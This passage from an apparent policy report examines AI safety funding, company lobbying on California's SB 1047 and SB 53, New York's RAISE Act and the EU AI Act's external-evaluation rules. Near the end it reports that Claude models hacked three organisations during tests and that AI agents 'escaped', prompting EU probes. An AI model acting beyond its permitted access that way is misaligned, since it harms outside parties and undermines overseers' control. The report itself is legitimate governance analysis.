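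But a company can welcome research on a serious harm if governments will pay for most of the remedies. Retraining workers costs Anthropic little, whereas an audit law would raise its costs and might delay its products. One kind of policy research could then crowd out another. Suppose a think tank has ten researchers, three of whom work on audits. It wins $5 million to study the labour market and can't hire quickly, so it moves two of the three to the new project. It now has a larger policy budget but only one researcher working on audits.

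Strauss and colleagues blame the narrowing of safety research on both commerce and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risks such as human extinction. In their account, alignment and testing grew out of a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main danger because it might one day act on its own. Harm from ordinary commercial use then seems less urgent. They believe this outlook spread through the companies and later reached universities.

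Their paper counts can't separate the two causes, because both would lead a company to study alignment. But the two should differ in their other effects. Someone who fears catastrophe has good reason to pay for strict oversight of developers, unlike a company that wants to avoid regulation. A funder interested only in catastrophe may also ignore everyday errors, which someone who wants a reliable product has reason to study.

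Philanthropists who fear catastrophe fund work on oversight. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival frontier developers. Tallinn's other priorities include liability laws and speed limits on AI. The Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, is exploring work on company oversight and expected to raise about $100 million for all its programmes in 2026. Fear of catastrophe therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI's policy round includes so little on oversight.

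A focus on catastrophic risk helps to explain why some funders neglect everyday harms. Coefficient's latest call for founders of new safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. That would probably exclude a proposal to study whether a chatbot gives poor patients worse medical advice, even though Coefficient does not sell chatbots.

The history of the field also suggests that worry about extinction doesn't inevitably produce technical work. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, theory and broad strategy account for two-thirds of the events from 2005 to 2013, but only 6% from 2024 to 2026. People with much the same fears moved to experiments once there were powerful models to experiment on. (Only nine events fall in the early period, so the percentage is rough.)

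Narrowing is the best supported of the four kinds of displacement. Companies seem to avoid research on how to oversee them for commercial reasons, and some philanthropists seem to neglect everyday harms because they are concerned with catastrophe. Even for narrowing, the evidence is about what funders support, and some of the research that appears to be missing continues under other names, such as AI ethics.

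### How to measure crowding out

The best way to test this is to study a grant programme that had to turn down good applicants. Researchers could track how much time each of the Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 rejected shortlisted applicants spent on policy research over three years. If they had the reviewers' scores, they could focus on applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who were probably about equally good.

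Suppose the grant winners spent 5% of their time on policy research and the unsuccessful applicants spent 15%. Assuming one researcher on each of the 60 projects, the grants would have displaced the equivalent of six full-time policy researchers. If both groups spent 5%, the grants would have displaced none.

The real study would be harder. A rejected applicant might soon get the same project funded by Coefficient, which would hide some of the effect. With only 101 projects, chance could produce a difference of several percentage points, so researchers would need to combine many rounds and funders. Most people who apply for alignment grants may also never have considered policy. A training fellowship with both technical and policy places would be more informative, especially if applicants said beforehand what they would do if rejected.

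Tracking grant applicants would also miss effects on the whole field. If technical grants raise salaries everywhere, the losing applicants benefit too, and policy institutes struggle to hire from either group. To detect this, researchers would have to compare policy organisations that need technical specialists with those that don't.

Public records could help test whether funders move money from one field to the other. *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduces a database of more than 4,500 AI safety grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. Some amounts are estimates and are marked as such. A researcher could use it to check whether philanthropists gave less to policy after large corporate gifts to technical work, or gave more because they no longer needed to pay for alignment.

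Sudden losses of funding offer another way to test for crowding out, because they have little to do with the quality of the research. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few months after its Future Fund had given $6.6 million to Redwood Research. If technical work had been keeping people out of policy, some staff at technical groups that lost funding should have moved into policy. But ChatGPT came out the same month and drew many people into AI policy for other reasons, so researchers would have to compare the groups that lost FTX money with similar groups that never had any.

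## What did companies do about the first US state safety bills?

In 2024 and 2025, lawmakers in California and New York considered three bills on severe risks from frontier AI models. Each bill at some point required developers to hire independent auditors. California's governor vetoed the first, and the other two became law only after lawmakers removed the audit requirement.

### California's SB 1047

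Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million in computing power to train. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many calculations.

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model and to be able to shut down any copies they controlled. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

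From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they complied. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents. The developer would have published a redacted report, and the state's Attorney General could have demanded the full one.

An early draft of the audit clause only set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. In June the committee proposed making audits mandatory from 2028 and requiring developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final version required audits from 2026 but dropped the certificate, so a bad audit alone would no longer have blocked a release.

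The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the law. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million, then $60 million. This fine applied only if the violation had harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without causing such harm or threat might still have faced a court order.

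### What companies said about SB 1047

IBM opposed California's AI safety bill outright, Google registered as "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Google claimed in its letter that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). A Meta representative called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reports.

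OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter on 21 August, a week before the Assembly passed it. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* quotes the letter, in which Jason Kwon warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. He wanted federal regulation of AI instead of "a patchwork of state laws", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*.

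Accounts of this letter differ. The Future of Life Institute lists third-party evaluations and incident reporting among the requirements that OpenAI objected to. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The passages that news outlets quoted fit Wiener's description better, because they concern who should regulate AI and where companies will locate.

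Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill in August. He said that it was a tough call and that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed rules that burdened it, but the bill would also have applied to xAI's models once they were large enough. His endorsement was personal and did not lead xAI to adopt a policy of backing such bills. The Future of Life Institute found no public position from xAI on either of the next two such bills.

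Trade groups were often harsher than the companies they represented. Google was willing to drop its opposition if legislators changed the bill, whereas TechNet, which represents Google, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of a coalition, told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. It also mentioned that many members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Another coalition letter, from the software industry association SIIA (2024), argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Before the bill had passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

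Transformer found that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to groups that did. But it noted that members don't necessarily agree with everything their trade group does. Companies join these groups for many reasons, such as taxes and privacy law, so it would be wrong to count Anthropic as an opponent just because it belongs to them. It is still fair to ask whether a company that disagreed with its trade group told legislators so.

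Some investors campaigned publicly. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false. Both investors owned stakes in OpenAI while presenting themselves as defenders of small companies.

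The claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse was badly misleading. The bill never made that a crime, and its final version has civil penalties for developers. Earlier drafts did mention perjury, but that crime requires lying under oath. Anthropic asked for the word to be removed because it was unnecessary.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic (2024) sent legislators a seven-page letter on 23 July under the heading "support if amended". It said that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so the law should provide some. But it did not want the state to decide in advance what a good safety plan contains, because officials with no experience of building AI models might require the wrong precautions. Anthropic had spent months writing its own plan and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product.

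Anthropic preferred a deterrence approach, in which developers would publish safety plans of their own design and the state would punish them for lying about the plans. If a plan fell short of good practice and that helped cause a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

Suppose two developers release models that can help design a pathogen. One tests for this and trains its model to refuse, while the other does neither. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would generally leave both alone at first. If a terrorist used the second model in an attack, a court could hold its developer liable for its poor safety plan. This lets companies experiment, but it relies on them to fear a lawsuit that might come only after many deaths. It also works poorly if the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

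Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's main requests and refused others.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit most enforcement to cases of actual harm | Largely accepted for fines |
| Let courts consider the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Accepted |
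| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Accepted |
| Remove identity checks on large customers of computing providers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove a catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused |

After the amendments, one of Anthropic's remaining worries was that a state agency could set binding requirements for private auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic's letter did not object to audits.

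Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if legislators made every change it asked for. In August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was not certain of this. The letter did not endorse the bill, but it was more favourable than anything Google, Meta or OpenAI wrote.

Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* criticizes the amendments from the other side, describing a bill with "a little less teeth". The amendments did weaken enforcement before any harm occurs, but they may also have given the bill a better chance of becoming law. The bill also kept its audits, so a company could weaken it and still leave it much stronger than its rivals would like.

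### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used for risky purposes.

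In his veto message, Newsom agreed with only part of the industry's case. He shared the worry about innovation but rejected the argument that regulation should be left to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His concern about small models would favor a broader law, which start-ups would have liked even less. Transformer later wrote that he had given in to industry pressure. The industry did pressure him before the veto, but this doesn't establish that he would otherwise have signed the bill.

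### California's SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report endorsed transparency and independent assessment of risks. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their work. The bill required developers to disclose what they did about severe risks, but it did not make them liable for catastrophes or forbid them from releasing dangerous models.

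The Assembly's privacy committee added an audit requirement to the bill in July, comparing developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Starting in 2030, an auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. The auditor would also have reported any part of the plan that was too vague to check, which would have discouraged developers from writing plans that were impossible to violate.

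The best argument against the clause was that the auditing industry was immature. Commenters on the experts' draft report had warned that auditors lacked standards and access to models. But the clause gave auditors more than four years to prepare, and the committee thought the requirement would help create a market for them. The public would have learned little from the results, because the Attorney General would have received only a summary and published it in an anonymised annual report.

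Legislators deleted the clause around the end of August, before any auditor could test whether it was workable. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The others included:

- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
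- removing contractors from the protections for whistleblowers, so that outside testers lost them;
- letting companies send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing the assessments.

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Without audits, the state also has fewer ways to detect violations. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, catching a company that broke its own safety rules would depend almost entirely on an employee speaking up.

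The committee's wording links the removal of audits to the bill's opponents, but not to a particular company. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Transformer reports that opponents made most of their complaints in Wiener's office rather than in public. They mentioned paperwork, trade secrets and differences between state laws.

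Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after legislators had removed the audits from the bill. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for applying "trust but verify" through disclosure. The committee had proposed audits because it thought disclosure could not provide that verification.

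Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, so endorsing it was a smaller concession than supporting audits would have been. But Anthropic also gave a good reason to turn voluntary practices into law, arguing that competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. A law limits Anthropic's freedom to cut back as well as its rivals'. The endorsement also put Anthropic publicly at odds with the trade groups, when no other frontier developer had backed the bill.

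### OpenAI's August 2025 letter

OpenAI did not publicly oppose SB 53, but it asked Newsom for a way around state requirements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to him on 11 August without naming the bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already made such an agreement and had announced that it would sign the European code.

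There were sensible reasons for this. Federal agencies have classified information and expertise that California lacks, and testing a model twice for the same danger wastes money. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger ones could more easily afford to follow.

However, neither alternative would have given Californians the same public disclosure and whistleblower protections as SB 53. The European code requires companies to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. An agreement to let federal officials test a model for national security risks doesn't require the company to tell the public how it manages those risks, and it doesn't protect whistleblowers. OpenAI asked California to accept either alternative as equivalent to the whole law, rather than asking for an exemption only from the requirements it already met elsewhere.

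Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubted that OpenAI's real aim was harmonisation. He pointed out that the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills. His view of OpenAI's motives is an inference, but anyone could check that its proposals lacked such principles.

Legislators adopted a narrower version of the idea. SB 53 prevents duplication by letting a state office accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict and addresses catastrophic risk. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

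### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 10 October, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a non-profit co-sponsor of SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said OpenAI had requested his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53. Calvin accused the company of using its litigation with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

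NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas. One was the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had criticised OpenAI's plans to restructure.

Kwon defended the subpoenas in public. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief in support of his position. Kwon said the brief raised legitimate questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

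Kwon's explanation fits the questions about money, since a company facing a lawsuit from a billionaire may reasonably want to know whether he is also paying its critics. It fits the request for documents about SB 53 less well, because the bill had no obvious bearing on the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". None of this proves that OpenAI meant to punish groups for supporting regulation. But a small non-profit can spend a large part of its budget answering a subpoena, and other groups may keep quiet to avoid one.

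### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after concluding that companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. He gave the leading AI companies an early draft about a year before the final negotiations and a second in December 2024. Some offered what he called "very substantive engagement". He said others, especially venture capital groups in California, gave no feedback and were later among the loudest groups spending money to stop the bill.

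An early version of New York's bill required annual independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. It is unclear who asked for the removal. The California committee that added audits to SB 53 in July cited New York's clause as a precedent, apparently working from the earlier text.

Even without audits, the bill went further than SB 53 in some respects. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue.

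Trade groups led the public opposition. NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and CCIA urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, and Tech:NYC warned that it could restrict innovation. The Future of Life Institute describes this as Meta opposing the bill "through multiple affiliated groups". Meta helped found Tech:NYC and belongs to CCIA, but both groups have other members, and these ties alone don't show that Meta asked for either campaign.

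The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent much more visibly. It signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 in New York in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organising petitions. The network also spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google advertisements against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. In some advertisements on X, it warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs.

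The AI Alliance later opposed the bill too. Meta and IBM founded the group to promote open AI development, and its members include universities such as Cornell and New York University. In December 2025 The Verge reported that the alliance had spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 in about a month on advertisements against the bill, and that these may have reached more than two million people.

The sum is tiny, but the universities' names could make the campaign look less like industry lobbying. Some of these universities also employ researchers who study AI's risks. A university may have joined to collaborate on open software and may have had no say in the advertisements, so its membership isn't evidence that its researchers opposed the bill. The university could make this clear by publicly distancing itself from the campaign.

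Anthropic took no official position on the bill while it was before the legislature. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and might endanger smaller companies, although it applied only to developers able to spend $100 million on training.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite that brought it much closer to California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The law now applies fully to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. After Hochul signed the law, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and called for federal legislation.

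### Positions on the three bills

The table leaves out trade groups, and separates formal positions from other statements.

| Company | Bill | Registered position | Other statements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended | Later said benefits likely outweighed costs | Anthropic; Future of Life Institute |
| Google | SB 1047 | Oppose unless amended | Warned of harm to California's AI industry | Transformer; Local News Matters |
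| IBM | SB 1047 | Oppose | – | Transformer |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Concerns | Said the bill would deter innovation | Transformer; Local News Matters |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Oppose, by letter | Preferred federal rules | OpenAI; OODA Loop |
| xAI | SB 1047 | None found | Musk personally supported it | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Support | Preferred federal rules | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
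| OpenAI | SB 53 | None found | Asked for other frameworks to count as compliance | Future of Life Institute; Lehane |
| Google, Meta, xAI | SB 53 | None found | – | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | RAISE Act | None found | Clark criticised its breadth | Future of Life Institute |

Companies took fewer formal positions against the later bills, perhaps because those bills required less of them, or because companies had learned to leave public opposition to trade groups, which attract less attention. The public record is consistent with both explanations, and legislators' notes from private meetings with companies would be the best way to distinguish between them.

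### Did the objections hold up?

The claim that SB 1047 would burden start-ups was mostly wrong. The bill would have treated a start-up that adapted an existing model, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, as a developer only if the original model was large enough and the adaptation alone cost more than $10 million.

A better version of the objection is that start-ups depend on free models from larger companies. If the bill had deterred Meta from releasing its next Llama, many start-ups would have lost a cheap alternative to OpenAI's products. The Los Angeles Times reported 20 million downloads of Llama 3 within months of its release. This indirect harm was plausible, but its size would have depended on how a court judged Meta's precautions.

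In 2025 three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, complained that SB 53 focused on large developers and left out smaller ones whose models might be just as dangerous. This is a serious point, and Newsom had made a similar one, but it is hard to reconcile with the industry's campaign a year earlier, when lobbyists and investors warned that regulation would crush small companies.

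The objection about conflicting state laws was weak in 2024, when no other state had a comparable law. It became stronger once New York acted, because companies then faced different deadlines and definitions. But two laws truly conflict only if one requires something the other prohibits, and the California committee identified no differences of that kind. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's usual one. Companies do have to pay lawyers to follow two laws, though the rewrite of the RAISE Act reduced that cost.

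The strongest objection was about misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the person who intends harm, because a developer can't foresee every use of its model. Anthropic replied that developers can train a model, unlike a laptop, to refuse to help with an attack. This is convincing for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, where the company can also watch for abuse and block users.

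That argument is less convincing for a model that anyone can download and retrain. The committee's 2024 analysis cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). It compared this with a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. An attacker could therefore remove safeguards with very little training, and the only reliable precaution might be not to release the model.

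Legislators improved this part of SB 1047 by replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, and by excluding harms from information that people could easily find elsewhere. But the final text was still unclear. Its definition, read literally, covered a retrained copy only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap changes that worried the committee. A company that released open models had good reason to want clearer rules.

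That objection does not apply to SB 53, which requires disclosure and leaves liability for misuse to existing law. Chamber of Progress opposed it anyway, as it had opposed SB 1047, and then asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act.

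## What did companies seek in the European Union's AI rules?

While American states debated separate bills, the European Union passed one law for all its member countries. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts strict requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, drafted the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers then had to decide what to require of general-purpose models, which people can use for both risky and harmless tasks, and whether anyone outside the developer should test them.

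### OpenAI's 2022 paper

OpenAI feared that the Act would class all its models as high-risk. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made the paper public after *TIME* obtained it through freedom of information requests.

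Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on businesses that use a model for something risky, not on the company that built it. This makes some sense, because only a hospital knows how its staff use a chatbot. But the hospital can't retrain the model to fix a dangerous flaw.

OpenAI's paper described the company's safeguards at length and seemed to suggest these should be enough to keep its models out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights campaign group, took this to mean "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals. A Commission source recalled that OpenAI's staff had not said what good regulation would look like at a meeting three months before the paper.

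### The push for self-regulation

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the most powerful models, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Reuters, in Inquirer, 2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the codes would at first have carried no penalties. Under this plan, strict rules could apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4, the model behind it. Critics objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether the companies followed their codes.

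The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called the proposal a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France feared that regulation would put them even further behind American and Chinese rivals. Fortune (2023) reported that Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies, and that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying. The governments also had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying influenced the proposal.

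### What the Act gave them

| Request | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: don't class general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | Accepted; developers of these models have separate duties |
| OpenAI: drop an amendment that made AI high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work | Accepted; developers must label such content instead |
| OpenAI: exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Largely accepted for systems that don't materially influence decisions |
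| OpenAI: allow quick safety updates without a long official assessment | Developers need no official approval to update a general-purpose model |
| France, Germany and Italy: rely on codes of conduct without initial penalties | Refused; the duties are binding and carry fines, though following a code is one way to comply |

OpenAI got most of what it wanted. That doesn't prove its paper was the reason, because much bigger companies asked for similar things. Lawmakers also had good reason to reject a blanket high-risk label, which would have covered even a chatbot that only wrote poems.

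The three governments lost on their main point, but the Act's heaviest duties apply to few companies. These duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The independent experts who later wrote the detailed safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

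The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them but doesn't clearly require outside testing. Its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", "as appropriate", but doesn't settle who decides what is appropriate. That question was left to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

### The external evaluation clause

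The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, included independent expert assessment of risks and safeguards. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that either third-party evaluators or the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, might carry it out. The second draft kept external assessors. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage welcomed the decision to let non-EU citizens do the work, which mattered because many experienced evaluators are British or American.

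Lobbyists wanted the Code to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it. They argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few people were qualified to assess systemic risks, and that the Act's preamble left the choice of method to developers. They also complained that other parts of the draft went beyond the Act and could expose trade secrets.

The third draft, in March 2025, moved closer to what companies wanted. According to the campaign group WITNESS (2025), it gave them significant room to avoid external assessment if they had enough expertise in-house or if the model was "similarly safe" to one already assessed. The expertise exemption could have made the requirement meaningless, since the companies that build the most advanced models employ many of the world's experts on them. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) also mentions a grace period until November 2025.

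The think tank interface proposed a stricter rule, under which a company could skip external assessment only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, came out in July 2025 and is close to that proposal. It has no exemption for in-house expertise. A developer must have independent evaluators test the model unless:

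- the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer; or
- an early search finds no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 working days.

A developer that searches for an evaluator and finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This addresses the complaint about a shortage of evaluators without letting companies opt out at will. A company could still avoid evaluation, though, by offering terms so poor that no good evaluator would accept them.

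The first exception has a larger gap. To use it, a developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", which can be one that went on sale before the Code was published, even if no outsider ever tested it. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 after testing it only in-house, and a year later builds a cheaper one that gets the same scores on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities. If the company knows of no other reason to think the new model is riskier, it can release that model without outside evaluation too. The gap matters less for each company's most advanced model, which will usually outscore its predecessors.

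When the clause applies, it gives evaluators more than they usually get from a private contract. They should get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and about 20 working days for most kinds of test. The developer can't store or analyse their test results without permission. However, the clause covers tests of models, not third-party audits of whether a company keeps its promises, and it gives evaluators no explicit right to publish their findings.

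Developers had many chances to influence the drafts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists workshops for them and a survey on the first draft that received 354 responses. After the third draft, the Commission again offered workshops for developers, while the chairs planned others for businesses that build on the models and for campaign groups. It is reasonable to consult the companies that must follow the rules, and the outcome of the in-house exemption shows that they didn't always get what they wanted.

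### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the spread of AI in Europe. OpenAI soon cited its decision to sign when it asked California to exempt it from state rules.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach. It therefore accepted external evaluation, despite having taken no public position on similar bills in the United States.

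Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection has some basis on external evaluation, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and because it didn't sign the Code, it has to show in another way that its methods are good enough.

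### Delay and enforcement

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Mistral signed the Code the same month. A company can sincerely do both, since it might prefer no new rules but want clear ones if they are coming anyway.

The Commission refused a general pause, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028. The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

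Until then, regulators had to rely on companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but had not been offered access. Anthropic agreed to share it in June. Anthropic has supported more state safety bills than OpenAI, but OpenAI was quicker to offer the Commission access. Anthropic may have worried about security, since a hacking model could do great damage if someone stole it from an EU agency.

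The Commission can now investigate developers, order them to fix problems and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's latest quarterly rate of revenue, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said that refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model is an offence in itself.

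OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's outside testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model access to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. External evaluation can therefore cause accidents as well as reveal dangers, which is a good reason for the Code to require evaluators to have their own security procedures.

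By early September the Commission had asked several developers about their security, safety and copyright practices, the first reported use of its new powers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about the break-ins. The questions also covered external evaluation, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

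On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

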